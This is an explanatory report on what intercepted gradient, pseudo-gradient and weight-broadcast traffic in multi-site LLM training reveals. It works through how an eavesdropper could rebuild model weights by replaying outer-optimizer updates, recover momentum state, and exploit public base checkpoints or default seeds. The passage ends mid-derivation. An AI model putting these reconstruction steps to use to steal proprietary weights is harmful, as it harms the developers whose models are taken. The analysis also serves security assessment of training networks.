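# What Intercepted Gradient and Synchronization Traffic Reveals About Models

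## What crosses the links when a model is trained at several sites

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Most training runs take place inside one data center because the chips that share the work must exchange data constantly and fast. Some developers now spread a single run over several data centers, or sites, which may be in different parts of a country. The practical reason, according to *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), is that powering, connecting and synchronizing thousands of chips in one place is hard, and several smaller clusters may be easier to find.

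The sites have to send each other data about the model throughout the training run. Someone who taps a long-distance link and records the traffic might learn the weights, some of the training text, or facts about the run such as the size of the model. How much they learn depends heavily on what the sites send, which varies widely between training methods.

### One training step

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and outputs wx for an input x. The training data has two examples, an input of 1 with a correct output of 3 and an input of 2 with a correct output of 4. If w starts at 1, the model outputs 1 and 2, which are both too low. If the error on each example is half the squared difference between the model's output and the correct output y, the slope of the error as w changes is x(wx − y). This slope is the gradient. It is −2 for the first example and −4 for the second, and the minus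 signs mean that raising w lowers the error.

A batch is the set of examples that one step uses. With both examples in the batch, the average gradient is −3. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, subtracts the gradient times a small factor called the learning rate from the weight. At a learning rate of 0.1, w moves from 1 to 1.3, and the next step begins from there.

In a real model the gradient is a list with one entry for each weight, and batches are large. In their 2023 experiments, Douillard and colleagues used 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens (word pieces) per step, or about half a million tokens. They used AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. It keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of that weight's step.

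Even the toy gradient contains the input x as a factor. This is the basis of gradient inversion, which recovers training examples from the gradient computed on them.

### Gradients, weights and activations

Data-parallel training is the standard way to share the work. Each worker (a group of chips, usually one site) holds a complete copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own share of the batch. In the example, one worker computes a gradient of −2 and the other −4. They then run an all-reduce, which gives both the average, −3. Both copies move to 1.3, so they stay identical.

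Sending gradients at every step means sending one number per weight across the links, and steps may be only a few hundred milliseconds apart. For a model with 12 billion weights, at 16 bits per number, one gradient takes up 24 gigabytes. A link of 5 gigabits per second (Gbps) needs 38 seconds to carry it. Developers who train across sites therefore look for something else to send. The leading alternative is the pseudo-gradient, the difference between a worker's weights before and after a long stretch of training on its own.

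The weights themselves also cross the links. A worker that joins late needs a current copy, and a central server that merges the workers' updates may send the new weights back after each merge. Some recent systems routinely send pieces of the weights in both directions.

Pipeline-parallel training divides the model instead of the data. One site holds the early layers and another holds the later ones. Suppose the early part is a single weight of 1.5 and the later part a single weight of 2. For the input 2, the early site computes 3, called an activation, and sends it to the later site, which multiplies it by 2 and outputs 6. If the right answer is 8, the slope of the error at the output is −2, and the later site sends back −2 × 2 = −4, the activation gradient. The early site uses this to compute the gradient for its own weight, −4 × 2 = −8. Neither weight crosses the link. The traffic over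 a given link grows with the amount of text in the batch and the width of the layers, but not with the number of layers. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) cites systems that train this way over unreliable networks and re-route the computation when a machine fails. Recovering text from activations is a different problem from recovering it from gradients.

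### DiLoCo line by line

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) made pseudo-gradients a serious option for language models. It derives from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. With M workers and shared weights θ, one synchronization round runs as follows.

1. Every worker m starts from the same shared weights, $\theta_{\text{old}}$.
2. The worker draws a batch from its own share of the data.
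3. It computes the gradient on that batch.
4. An inner optimizer, AdamW, changes the worker's own copy of the weights. The worker repeats lines 2 to 4 for H steps, and nothing crosses the links between workers in that time.
5. The worker subtracts its new weights from the old ones: $\Delta_m = \theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_m$. This is its pseudo-gradient.
6. The workers, or a server, average the pseudo-gradients: $\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \Delta_m$.
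7. An outer optimizer applies the average to the shared weights. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum, which in its common form first updates a running total, $v \leftarrow \mu v + \Delta$, and then sets $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta(\Delta + \mu v)$.
8. Every worker replaces its copy with $\theta_{\text{new}}$ and the next round begins.

Line 5 subtracts the new weights from the old, so the result can be subtracted like a gradient. The running total v keeps part of each earlier round's movement, with older rounds counting for less, so the update is larger in directions the workers keep moving. Douillard and colleagues settled on an outer learning rate η of 0.7 and a momentum μ of 0.9, and found that simply averaging the workers' weights did clearly worse.

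In a worked example with the one-weight model, each worker holds one of the two examples and takes H = 2 local steps, using plain gradient steps at a rate of 0.1 in place of AdamW. The worker with the input 1 moves from 1 to 1.2 to 1.38, so its pseudo-gradient is −0.38. The worker with the input 2 moves from 1 to 1.4 to 1.64, which gives −0.64. The average is −0.51. In the first round v starts at zero and becomes −0.51, and the outer step adds 0.7 × (0.51 + 0.9 × 0.51), or about 0.68. This moves the shared weight from 1 to 1.68, closer to 2.2, the value that fits both examples best.

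If the workers use an all-reduce, only line 6 uses the links, because each worker can then carry out line 7 from numbers it already holds. If a server does the averaging and the outer step, line 8 also uses the links, and the return traffic can be a full copy of the weights. In the 2023 experiments, the outer step ran on a server connected to the workers' machines. Later experiments by the same group used an all-reduce and no server.

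AdamW's running averages stay at each site in either case. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronizing them too, which requires sending three times as much data, and found no significant benefit.

In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model of 150 million weights for 64,000 local steps, synchronizing every 500 steps (H = 500), or 128 times in total. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better), against 15.30 for data-parallel training with the same amount of data and 500 times the communication. Lengthening the interval from H = 50 to H = 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent. These were small models, the largest with 400 million weights.

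H affects both how many messages an eavesdropper sees and what each one contains. At H = 1, if the local steps are plain gradient descent, a pseudo-gradient is the gradient times the learning rate. At H = 500, it is the net result of 500 steps on 500 different batches, so each example's contribution is mixed with all the others.

### Fragments, overlap and 4-bit numbers

DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not its peaks. At the end of a round, the workers must exchange the changes to every weight at once, and they sit idle until the transfer finishes. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) removed most of that burst by dividing the weights into fragments of a few layers each that synchronize at different times. With H = 100 and two fragments, each fragment still trains for 100 steps between exchanges, but one synchronizes at steps 100,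 200 and so on, and the other at steps 150, 250 and so on. In a 24-layer model with three layers per fragment, the peak falls by a factor of eight.

The workers also stop waiting. A worker sends its pseudo-gradient for a fragment, carries on training for τ steps while the exchange is under way, and then mixes the result with the copy it has changed in the meantime:

$$\theta \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{local}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{synchronized}}$$

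At α = 0 the synchronized version replaces the local one, and at α = 0.5 the two count equally. Unless α is 0, a worker's weights after a merge therefore depend partly on local changes that were not in the intercepted message. Delays of up to ten steps raised the final error by less than 0.2 percent.

The rest of the reduction in traffic comes from rounding. Each worker rounds its pseudo-gradient to 4 bits per weight before sending it, with one bit for the sign and three for the exponent. A message therefore contains the direction each weight moved and the distance, rounded roughly to the nearest power of two. The receiving worker adds up the contributions at full 32-bit precision. In tests up to the billion-weight scale, the rounding did not visibly harm the model.

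When a model with one billion weights was trained on 25 billion tokens of text, data-parallel training exchanged 441 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 1.10 terabytes, with almost the same final error (2.67 and 2.66). Synchronizing every 100 steps reduced the traffic by a factor of 100, and sending each number in fewer bits reduced it by another factor of four. On a 1 Gbps link, the data-parallel run would take 109 hours and the Streaming DiLoCo run 0.88 hours. The reduction also makes the traffic easier for an eavesdropper to store, because 1.1 terabytes fits on an ordinary disk.

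### Training across four US regions

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of April 23, reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model (parameters are also called weights) across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. Existing connections between data centers can supply that capacity. The accompanying paper lists eight workers, with one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. The system extends Streaming DiLoCo so that no worker waits for the others, and a central program merges whatever has arrived.

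The announcement also says that training ran more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. Douillard, Rush and colleagues themselves call the comparison somewhat contrived, because nobody had reserved bandwidth beyond the minimum, and a large data-parallel run would have reserved it in advance. The more relevant finding here is that a 12-billion-parameter run works over links of this size.

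The announcement also gives figures of 0.84 Gbps against 198 Gbps for data-parallel training across eight data centers, but these come from a simulation, not from the 12-billion-parameter run. The simulation assumes a model with 5 billion weights, one second of computing per step, and a target of workers computing 95 percent of the time. The lower figure also assumes 4-bit messages; at 16 bits the requirement is 3.3 Gbps. Longer steps reduce the bandwidth needed, and at five seconds per step the 0.84 and 198 Gbps requirements fall to 0.17 and 40 Gbps.

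The four-region run was an experiment on a custom architecture, so it is evidence that the method works at that size, but not that Google trains its flagship models this way. Douillard and colleagues noted in 2025 that other groups had already scaled DiLoCo to 10 billion parameters. The 2026 paper cites Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model whose developers pre-trained it over the internet, so some cross-site training traffic travels outside any one company's network.

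### The eavesdropper

A passive eavesdropper, who records traffic on a link without altering it, is a weak attacker by the standards of computer security. According to the security policy (*SECURITY.md*) of PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models, anyone with access to the network of a distributed PyTorch job can run arbitrary code on its machines, and so would have little need to decode gradients.

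How much a recording reveals depends on which links and directions it covers. Suppose the two workers in the one-weight example report to a central server, and the tap is on the link of the worker that holds the input 1. The outbound traffic contains −0.38, which reflects only that worker's data. The inbound traffic contains either the new shared weight, 1.68, or the average change, depending on the design. A tap that records only outbound traffic captures neither the shared weight nor anything about the other worker. Traffic from an all-reduce is harder to interpret because a single link may carry only parts of the vectors, or sums that several workers have already contributed to.

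To read the numbers being sent, an eavesdropper also needs the traffic to be in plaintext. If it is encrypted (ciphertext), the eavesdropper can still see the size, timing and direction of messages.

What an eavesdropper can learn also depends on what they already know. The numbers in a message are of little use without the architecture, which determines which weight in which layer each number belongs to. The training code supplies the message format, the optimizers and their settings. The random seed matters because a new model usually starts from pseudo-random weights, and someone with the seed, the code and a matching software setup may be able to reproduce them. If the developer started from a public base model, the eavesdropper can download the starting weights. All this knowledge matters more when the sites send pseudo-gradients than when they send weights. An eavesdropper who intercepts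 pseudo-gradients of −0.38 and −0.64 and knows the outer optimizer can calculate that the shared weight rose by 0.68 in the first round, but needs the starting value of 1 to calculate the new weight.

An attacker could obtain plaintext if the operator left a link unencrypted, if the attacker stole the keys, or if the attacker controlled a device that handles the data before encryption or after decryption, such as a network card or a switch. A stolen long-term key does not always decrypt old recordings, because some protocols create fresh keys for each connection that cannot be derived from the long-term key alone. If the compromised device is a server that holds the model, the attacker can copy the weights directly and does not need the traffic. Interception is therefore most useful to an attacker who has reached the network equipment but not the machines behind it.

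Common communication libraries do not secure this traffic on their own. Because NCCL, the NVIDIA Collective Communication Library, moves data between GPUs in large training jobs, *Demystifying NCCL* (2025) analyzes its traffic patterns. According to NVIDIA's *Setup* guide, NCCL does not encrypt network communication by default and leaves it to the user to provide a secure network. Users can build the library with support for TLS, the protocol that also protects web traffic, and give every process in the job the same secret key. This encrypts only connections that go through NCCL's own TCP sockets, not InfiniBand and other transports that let network cards write directly into another machine's memory, or plug-ins with their own transport. PyTorch also sends its distributed messages unencrypted, for speed, and the project describes its distributed features as intended for internal communication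 only.

NVIDIA's defaults show that an operator has to add encryption between sites, but they don't establish that real links carry plaintext. An operator can encrypt traffic in the network equipment at each end of a link, below the level of any library, without changing the training software. The defaults also don't apply to Google's four-region run, which used the company's own Pathways software on its own chips. The analysis assumes readable content until it turns to encrypted traffic.

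## When the traffic carries the weights themselves

Someone who intercepts pseudo-gradients also needs the starting weights to reconstruct the trained model. But several kinds of training traffic contain the weights themselves. An eavesdropper on that traffic can start recording at any point in the run, because each complete copy of the weights is usable without earlier traffic.

### Fragments in Decoupled DiLoCo

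In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the workers do not compute their own pseudo-gradients. They send their weights to a central program, the synchronizer, which does the subtraction. The paper gives one algorithm for the workers and another for the synchronizer. For a single fragment p, they fit together like this:

1. After every local step, worker m sends the synchronizer some counters: the steps it has taken, and the steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
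2. When the fragment is due, the synchronizer waits for counters from at least K workers. It then pulls the current weights of the fragment, $\theta_{m,p}$, from every worker that has reported.
3. It decides how much each worker counts by multiplying the tokens the worker has processed by its tokens per step.
4. It compares the workers' weights with its own previous copy of the fragment, $\Theta_p$, and merges the differences into a pseudo-gradient. The outer optimizer uses this to produce a new $\Theta_p$.
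5. It sends the new $\Theta_p$ to the workers, and each one overwrites its local copy.

The messages in lines 2 and 5 contain weights. The experiments used 24 fragments and synchronized each one every 24 steps, so one fragment traveled in each direction at every step. After 24 steps, every weight in the model had been sent in both directions. The counters also reveal the worker's batch size, which is tokens divided by steps.

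A recording of one worker's outbound fragments contains pieces from 24 different training steps, because the worker keeps training between fragments. The paper doesn't report a test of how well a model assembled from these pieces works. The return traffic gives a cleaner copy, because the synchronizer changes each fragment only when it is due. The latest versions of all 24 fragments therefore make up exactly the shared model that the synchronizer holds at that moment.

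A 16-bit copy of a 12-billion-parameter model is 24 gigabytes, the same size as its gradient, so it also takes about 38 seconds to send at 5 Gbps. At 2 Gbps, the lowest speed Douillard gives for the four-region run, it takes about 96 seconds. At 32 bits per weight, these times double to about 77 and 192 seconds. All of these are minimum times, because with one fragment sent per step, a full cycle takes 24 steps however fast the link is.

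The paper does not settle which precision applies. Its figures of 16 and 4 bits refer to the pseudo-gradients that the synchronizer's shards exchange and combine in an all-reduce. Each worker has one shard, which runs on ordinary processors. The paper also does not specify where the shards are. If each shard is at the same site as its worker, the weights never leave the site, and the long-distance links carry only the all-reduce. The paper's bandwidth estimates assume this kind of traffic between data centers. If all the shards are at one site, the other sites' weights do cross the links. The algorithms therefore show that the workers and the synchronizer exchange weights, but not that Google sent a copy of the model across the country every 24 steps.

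### Copies for workers that join or recover

One kind of transfer in Decoupled DiLoCo carries weights between sites regardless of where the shards are. A worker that joins partway through the run, or returns after a long failure, needs a complete and recent copy of the model. It waits for the synchronizer to send a fragment and a record of how far the run has progressed, then requests a healthy worker's state. Once the healthy worker has reached that point in the run, it sends all its weights and its inner optimizer's state. The receiving worker stores any fragments that arrive during the transfer and applies them afterward.

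A transfer of the weights and AdamW's two running averages contains three numbers for every weight. For the 12-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per number, the transfer is 72 gigabytes and takes just under two minutes at 5 Gbps. An eavesdropper gets more from it than from a normal round, and can use the running averages to continue the training from that point instead of restarting the optimizer from nothing.

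How often an operator sends a complete copy of the weights depends on failures and on how the operator uses spare chips. In one set of experiments, four workers trained a model with 2 billion weights, and up to twelve more joined intermittently to imitate a daily cycle of spare capacity. An operator who did this across sites could send as many as twelve complete copies per cycle. Ordinary data-parallel training also has to send each new worker a complete copy.

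### Weight gathering in sharded training

Fully sharded training moves weights far more often. Developers use it when a model and its optimizer state do not fit in one chip's memory. Each chip stores only a slice of every layer. Just before computing a layer, the chips exchange slices so that each briefly holds the whole layer, and afterward they discard the slices they received. They usually gather the layer again to compute gradients.

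If two sites each held half of the slices, every pass through the model would send one half in each direction. An eavesdropper who recorded both directions would have the complete weights after a single pass. But training this way over a long-distance link would be very slow. Half of a 12-billion-parameter model is 12 gigabytes, which takes 19 seconds to send at 5 Gbps, and the sites would have to exchange halves twice per step before sending any gradients. Operators therefore normally keep this traffic inside a cluster, where an attacker would need a tap on the internal network. In *INTELLECT-2*, for example, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) sharded the weights across the training GPUs but used a separate system to send complete checkpoints to machines elsewhere.

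### Weight broadcasts in reinforcement learning

Those machines were generating text for reinforcement learning, a stage of training that usually follows pre-training. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the trainer changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Specialized software generates the attempts up to 12 times faster than general training software, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026). Developers therefore often generate text on separate machines, which can be at other sites. These machines need the latest weights because attempts from an outdated model are less useful for training the current one.

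The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way, with volunteers' machines around the world generating the attempts. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the trainer splits each new checkpoint into pieces and sends them to relay servers, and the volunteers' machines download the pieces over HTTP, the protocol that web pages use. The relays keep the last five checkpoints. A firewall admits only machines active in the run, and each machine checks a hash (a short fingerprint of the data) to verify the assembled file. Despite these measures, someone on the network path can read the checkpoints unless the operator encrypts the HTTP traffic with TLS.

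Miahi and Belilovsky, citing the INTELLECT-2 report, write that each round distributed a 62-gigabyte checkpoint in an average of 14 minutes. That is about 0.6 Gbps. An eavesdropper who recorded one full download would have a working copy of the model and could record another in the next round.

Prime Intellect had little to lose from this because it gave the weights to volunteers during the run and published the model afterward. A company that trains a private model with the same arrangement has more at stake. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, used generation clusters in different regions for its Composer 2 model. These clusters rebuilt the weights from a chain of updates in commercial cloud storage.

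The traffic in the other direction contains training data. The generating machines send their attempts and scores back to the trainer, in INTELLECT-2's case as ordinary data files. If that traffic is unencrypted, an eavesdropper can read the model's answers directly, without gradient inversion.

### Why most 16-bit weights stay the same

Sending a full checkpoint after every step is wasteful, because in reinforcement learning about 99 percent of the weight values that the generating machines use do not change in a step. Miahi and Belilovsky measured this over 400 steps on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Even in the worst steps, more than 98 percent stayed the same. Hu and colleagues found 99.3 to 99.4 percent unchanged on a model with 30 billion weights under five reinforcement learning setups, and at least 98 percent unchanged on models with 8 to 671 billion weights.

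About 99 percent of the weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step, and the optimizer changes nearly all of them. But it changes a precise 32-bit copy, while the model computes with a version rounded to BF16, a 16-bit format with only 128 values between one power of two and the next. Between 0.5 and 1, neighboring BF16 values are 0.0039 apart, so if a weight's precise copy starts at 0.6016, the rounded version stays at 0.6016 until the precise copy has moved by about 0.002. In a typical step, AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, which was 0.000003 in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments. The weight would need about 650 steps in the same direction before the rounded version used by the generating machines changed.

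Hu and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing number formats within one run, and found that fewer changes remained after coarser rounding. At each synchronization, 99.5 percent of the 32-bit values had changed, against 2.4 percent in FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16), 0.6 percent in BF16 and 0.07 percent in an 8-bit format. They also adopt a theory that reinforcement learning favors small updates in directions that matter less to the pretrained model, but the comparison shows that most of the sparsity appears when the values are rounded.

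The 99 percent figure should not apply to pre-training. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a single step tends to change the rounded value only of weights smaller than about 0.0008 in magnitude, and Miahi and Belilovsky say weights typically range from 0.01 to 1. Pre-training often uses learning rates around 100 times higher. This raises the threshold to about 0.08, well within that range, so many more values would change at each step. Reinforcement learning cannot easily use such rates, and in these experiments training became unstable above about 0.000005.

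### PULSESync and SparseRL-Sync

Both papers turn the finding into a way to send weights. In Miahi and Belilovsky's PULSESync, the trainer compares its new BF16 weights with the previous version and lists the positions that differ. It sends those positions and the new values, compressed with standard software, and the receiver overwrites the old values. This list is called a patch. For a 7-billion-parameter model in a live run over the public internet, patches averaged 108 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for a full checkpoint. On a link of 400 megabits per second, that reduces the download from 280 seconds to about two. (PULSELoCo, their companion method for traffic between trainers, sends pseudo-gradients instead.)

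SparseRL-Sync works in much the same way on larger models. On a 106-billion-parameter model split between 64 training and 64 generating GPUs, Hu and colleagues cut the broadcast time over an ordinary TCP network from 45.6 seconds to 2.26 seconds. Its messages also include the name, shape and number format of each block of weights, so an eavesdropper can tell which weights the numbers belong to without knowing the architecture beforehand.

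Suppose a model's four weights are 0.5, −1.25, 0.75 and 2, and the patch is "position 3, new value 0.7539". If someone who intercepts the patch already has the old weights, they can replace the third and get the exact new model. Otherwise, they learn only one of the four weights.

An eavesdropper with the starting checkpoint can apply the patches as the generating machines do and recover the current weights. During a 500-step run, Hu and colleagues applied a full update and a sparse update to the same previous weights at every synchronization, and the two results matched bit for bit each time. The match is exact because the patches contain new values rather than differences, so rounding errors don't build up from one patch to the next. The eavesdropper can also check the result against a hash of the complete weights, which PULSESync includes with each patch. The trainer signs a list of file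 hashes, which prevents tampering but does not hide the weights.

An eavesdropper gets the BF16 version of the weights, which runs exactly as it does on the generating machines. The eavesdropper does not get the trainer's 32-bit weights or optimizer state.

### Where the starting checkpoint comes from

Sometimes the starting checkpoint is public. Miahi and Belilovsky trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, whose weights anyone can download. If a company starts reinforcement learning from a public model, its private version differs from the public one only by the patches.

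Even if the starting model is private, PULSESync's trainer uploads a full checkpoint every 50 steps in addition to the patches, and storage keeps at least the last ten checkpoints. A generating machine downloads one when it joins, when it misses an update, or when its weights fail the hash check. An eavesdropper on the trainer's upload link therefore waits at most about 50 steps for a complete model. An eavesdropper on the link of a generating machine that never falls behind would see only patches after the machine's first download.

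SparseRL-Sync's algorithms assume that the receiver already has the weights and include no periodic full copy. The machines still have to load the model once, and if they do so over the tapped link, the eavesdropper needs a recording that goes back to that first transfer.

Patches alone reveal the model slowly because they often change the same positions. On the 30-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth step, about three quarters of the changed positions had already changed in an earlier step. Those figures imply that an eavesdropper would know roughly 3 percent of the weights after ten steps. Earlier research cited by Miahi and Belilovsky compared checkpoints from farther apart and found that reinforcement learning changes between 5 and 30 percent of a model's weights. On that evidence, a longer recording would reveal more, but most of the model would still be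 missing and the known weights would be scattered through nearly every layer, so the eavesdropper could not run it.

The result is similar when developers use LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. Hu and colleagues send these matrices in full each time because nearly all their values change. An eavesdropper would get the complete matrices but none of the frozen model. In either case, if the developer later publishes the starting model or someone steals it, the eavesdropper can apply the recorded updates to obtain the private version.

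## Rebuilding the weights by adding up intercepted updates

When sites exchange pseudo-gradients, no single message contains the model. Each worker applies the average pseudo-gradient to its own copy of the weights, so all workers finish every round with identical weights. The outer optimizer uses no training data or random numbers, so an eavesdropper who starts from the same weights and applies the same averages ends with the same model.

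### Repeating the outer optimizer

Let g(t) be the average pseudo-gradient in round t, θ(t) the shared weights after that round, α the outer learning rate and μ the momentum. If m is the optimizer's running total, which starts at zero, DiLoCo's outer step is:

$$m(t) = \mu\, m(t-1) + g(t)$$

$$\theta(t) = \theta(t-1) - \alpha\big(\mu\, m(t) + g(t)\big)$$

An eavesdropper who intercepts every g and knows θ(0), α and μ can compute both lines for every round. They can discard each g after using it, so they need to store only one weight vector and one momentum vector. For a 12-billion-parameter model at 32 bits per number, the two vectors together take up 96 gigabytes.

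Suppose a model has one weight that starts at 2, and the workers use DiLoCo's settings of α = 0.7 and μ = 0.9. The average pseudo-gradients in the first three rounds are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. The last two columns show the result for an eavesdropper who misses the second round and treats its g as zero.

| Round | g | m | θ | m without round 2 | θ without round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 1.867 | 0.100 | 1.867 |
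| 2 | 0.05 | 0.140 | 1.744 | 0.090 | 1.810 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.146 | 1.638 | 0.101 | 1.733 |

With all three updates, the eavesdropper gets 1.638, the same as the workers. Without the second, they get 1.733. The error was 0.067 after round 2 and 0.095 after round 3, and it keeps growing even if they hear everything from then on. The momentum applies part of each update again in every later round, so one update g eventually moves the weight by

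$$\alpha g\,(1 + \mu + \mu^2 + \dots) = \frac{\alpha g}{1-\mu}$$

For the missing 0.05, that comes to 0.35, or seven times the update itself. About half of this builds up within six rounds. Adding up the contributions of all T rounds gives the weights in one formula:

$$\theta(T) = \theta(0) - \frac{\alpha}{1-\mu}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-\mu^{\,T-t+2}\right) g(t)$$

Lost updates harm training much less than they harm the eavesdropper's copy. Douillard and colleagues randomly dropped half of the workers' pseudo-gradients in their original DiLoCo experiments, and perplexity rose by only 2.1 percent even when the workers had different kinds of data. The workers compute their next gradients on the weights they hold, so later training corrects for what was lost. The eavesdropper's copy doesn't affect the gradients, so its errors go uncorrected until a copy of the weights crosses the link.

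### The settings an eavesdropper has to know

The outer optimizer has few settings, and most developers choose them from a narrow range. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) tests momentum values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and outer learning rates from 0.5 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The researchers tuned these settings on a 178-million-weight model and reused them on larger ones, because earlier research found that the best values barely change with model size.

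An eavesdropper who knows the starting weights could therefore find α and μ by trial and error. In the formula above, α just multiplies the sum, so they need only one running sum per candidate μ and can try any α afterward. The right combination should produce a model that predicts ordinary text well.

What an eavesdropper has to compute also depends on how the workers average their updates. If they use an all-reduce, the average itself crosses the links. An eavesdropper who instead intercepts the separate pseudo-gradients has to combine them as the workers do. When the workers had different kinds of data, Douillard and colleagues weighted each pseudo-gradient in proportion to the number of examples behind it, so a plain average would be slightly wrong in every round.

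In a method called IsoLoCo, Horoi and colleagues also break the average pseudo-gradient for each weight matrix into separate directions and give them all the same strength before applying momentum. This step depends only on g, so an eavesdropper who knows about it can repeat it. But they need the whole matrix to do so, whereas in ordinary DiLoCo they can rebuild each weight independently.

### Systems that rebuild models from updates

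Several training systems already rebuild models this way with the operator's cooperation. One of them trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how each participant trains for 30 steps, uploads a heavily compressed pseudo-gradient to cloud storage, downloads the other participants' uploads and applies the average to its own copy of the model. All the copies end each round with the same weights, even though no participant has sent any weights.

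The outer optimizer in that run has no momentum and subtracts α times the average. An eavesdropper would still need some inside knowledge to repeat this step. A validator program scores the uploads and selects which ones count in each round, and the participants rescale the uploads so that no unusually large one dominates. The developers also lowered α from 1 to 0.65 late in the run, when progress had stalled. An eavesdropper who kept using 1 would have applied every later update at about 1.5 times its proper size. Intercepting this run's traffic would have gained an eavesdropper little, because anyone could join the run and the developers published checkpoints from during and after training.

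*Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is much closer to a network tap, and it works on ordinary data-parallel training. It backs up the model without interrupting the training machines. Network switches copy the averaged gradients as they pass and send the copies to separate servers, which start with the same model and apply the same optimizer. These servers never see training data or compute gradients.

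To check the result, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained ResNet152, an image classifier with 60 million weights, for 500 steps on four machines while one server kept its own copy of the model up to date. After every step, they compared the weights and optimizer state on the training machines with those on the server and found no differences to the eighth decimal place. In another run, they stopped training at every second step and restored it from the server's copy, and the error curve was identical to that of an uninterrupted run.

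A 28-core server without a GPU needed about half a second to apply one AdamW update to a language model with 6.7 billion weights, and two such servers kept up with the training of a model with 13 billion weights. An eavesdropper needs so little hardware because the optimizer step takes only a few operations per weight. The eavesdropper doesn't have to compute the gradient, which takes far more computation because it requires running the whole model on a batch of text.

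Collecting the gradients was harder. Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the training software to mark each piece of the averaged gradient once and number the pieces, and they configured the network not to lose any. They also copied traffic from two machines in the all-reduce ring, because neither machine sends every piece in its final form. An outsider would have to sort the traffic without the marks. The communication library sends pieces in a predictable order, which would help, but the researchers did not test this.

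Two other systems use the same arithmetic to bring a new group of machines into a data-parallel run. According to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), a group that has the latest checkpoint but has done no training can contribute a gradient of zero and still reach the same state as the others. *Libra* (2026) describes a similar procedure, in which the new group first loads the weights and AdamW's two running averages, taking 4.4 seconds of a step that lasts almost two minutes. The group then contributes zeros and applies the average gradient from the other machines, just as an eavesdropper would apply it.

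In all of these systems, the operator supplies the starting state and makes sure the updates arrive complete. The systems are good evidence that adding up updates can rebuild the weights of real models, but an outsider would still have to obtain the same starting state and a complete set of updates.

### When the starting weights are unknown

Without θ(0), the sum of the updates gives only the difference θ(T) − θ(0), which is −0.362 in the one-weight example. An eavesdropper who guesses a starting weight of 0 gets a final weight of −0.362 instead of 1.638, and the error stays at 2 however many updates they intercept.

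A large model has the same problem in almost every weight. Some small parts are exceptions, because developers usually start biases (constants that a layer adds to its output) at 0 and the scaling factors in normalization layers at 1. But the large matrices, which hold nearly all the weights, usually start with random values. Substituting a different set of random values doesn't help, because the result would be wrong by the difference between those values and the actual ones.

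If the run began from a public model, the eavesdropper can download the starting weights, θ(0). Douillard and colleagues began most of their experiments from a model they had already trained for 24,000 steps, but found that starting from random weights raised perplexity by only about 0.1. A developer who wants to keep the starting weights private therefore sacrifices little performance by starting from random ones.

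However, random starting weights may give no protection against someone who has the seed and the code. The seed is a single number, and training scripts often include a default value. A developer who publishes the code and leaves the default in place may have revealed the starting weights without publishing them.

The eavesdropper can also start later, from a checkpoint captured during the run. They need a copy of the weights and, if the outer optimizer uses momentum, the running total m at that moment. The outer optimizer in the Covenant-72B run has no momentum, so the weights alone are enough. In the one-weight example, m is 0.10 after round 1. If the eavesdropper captures the weight of 1.867 at that point but assumes m is zero, their copy is at 1.746 after round 3 instead of 1.638, and the error grows toward 0.567.

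The eavesdropper can get m in two ways. One is to capture two copies from consecutive rounds and solve for m, since the difference between them equals α(μm + g) and m is the only unknown. The other is to record updates before capturing the checkpoint. At μ = 0.9, an update from 44 rounds earlier contributes to m at less than 1 percent of its original size, so recording 44 rounds of updates gives a close approximation.

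The calculation also works backward. If a developer publishes the final weights of a run, someone who recorded all the updates can undo them one round at a time and recover the model as it was after any earlier round, including versions the developer never released.

### The trace of the start that weight decay leaves

A pseudo-gradient can contain some information about the weights themselves. AdamW includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step to keep the weights from growing too large. With inner learning rate η, decay setting λ and a step u that depends on the gradients, one local step is

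$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta u$$

After H local steps, the decay has multiplied the starting weight by $(1-\eta\lambda)^H$. The average pseudo-gradient is therefore the sum of two parts:

$$g(t) = c\,\theta(t-1) + a(t), \qquad c = 1-(1-\eta\lambda)^H$$

The first part is a fixed fraction of the current weight, and the second, a(t), is the movement that comes from the data. Averaging does not remove the first part because every worker began the round from the same weights.

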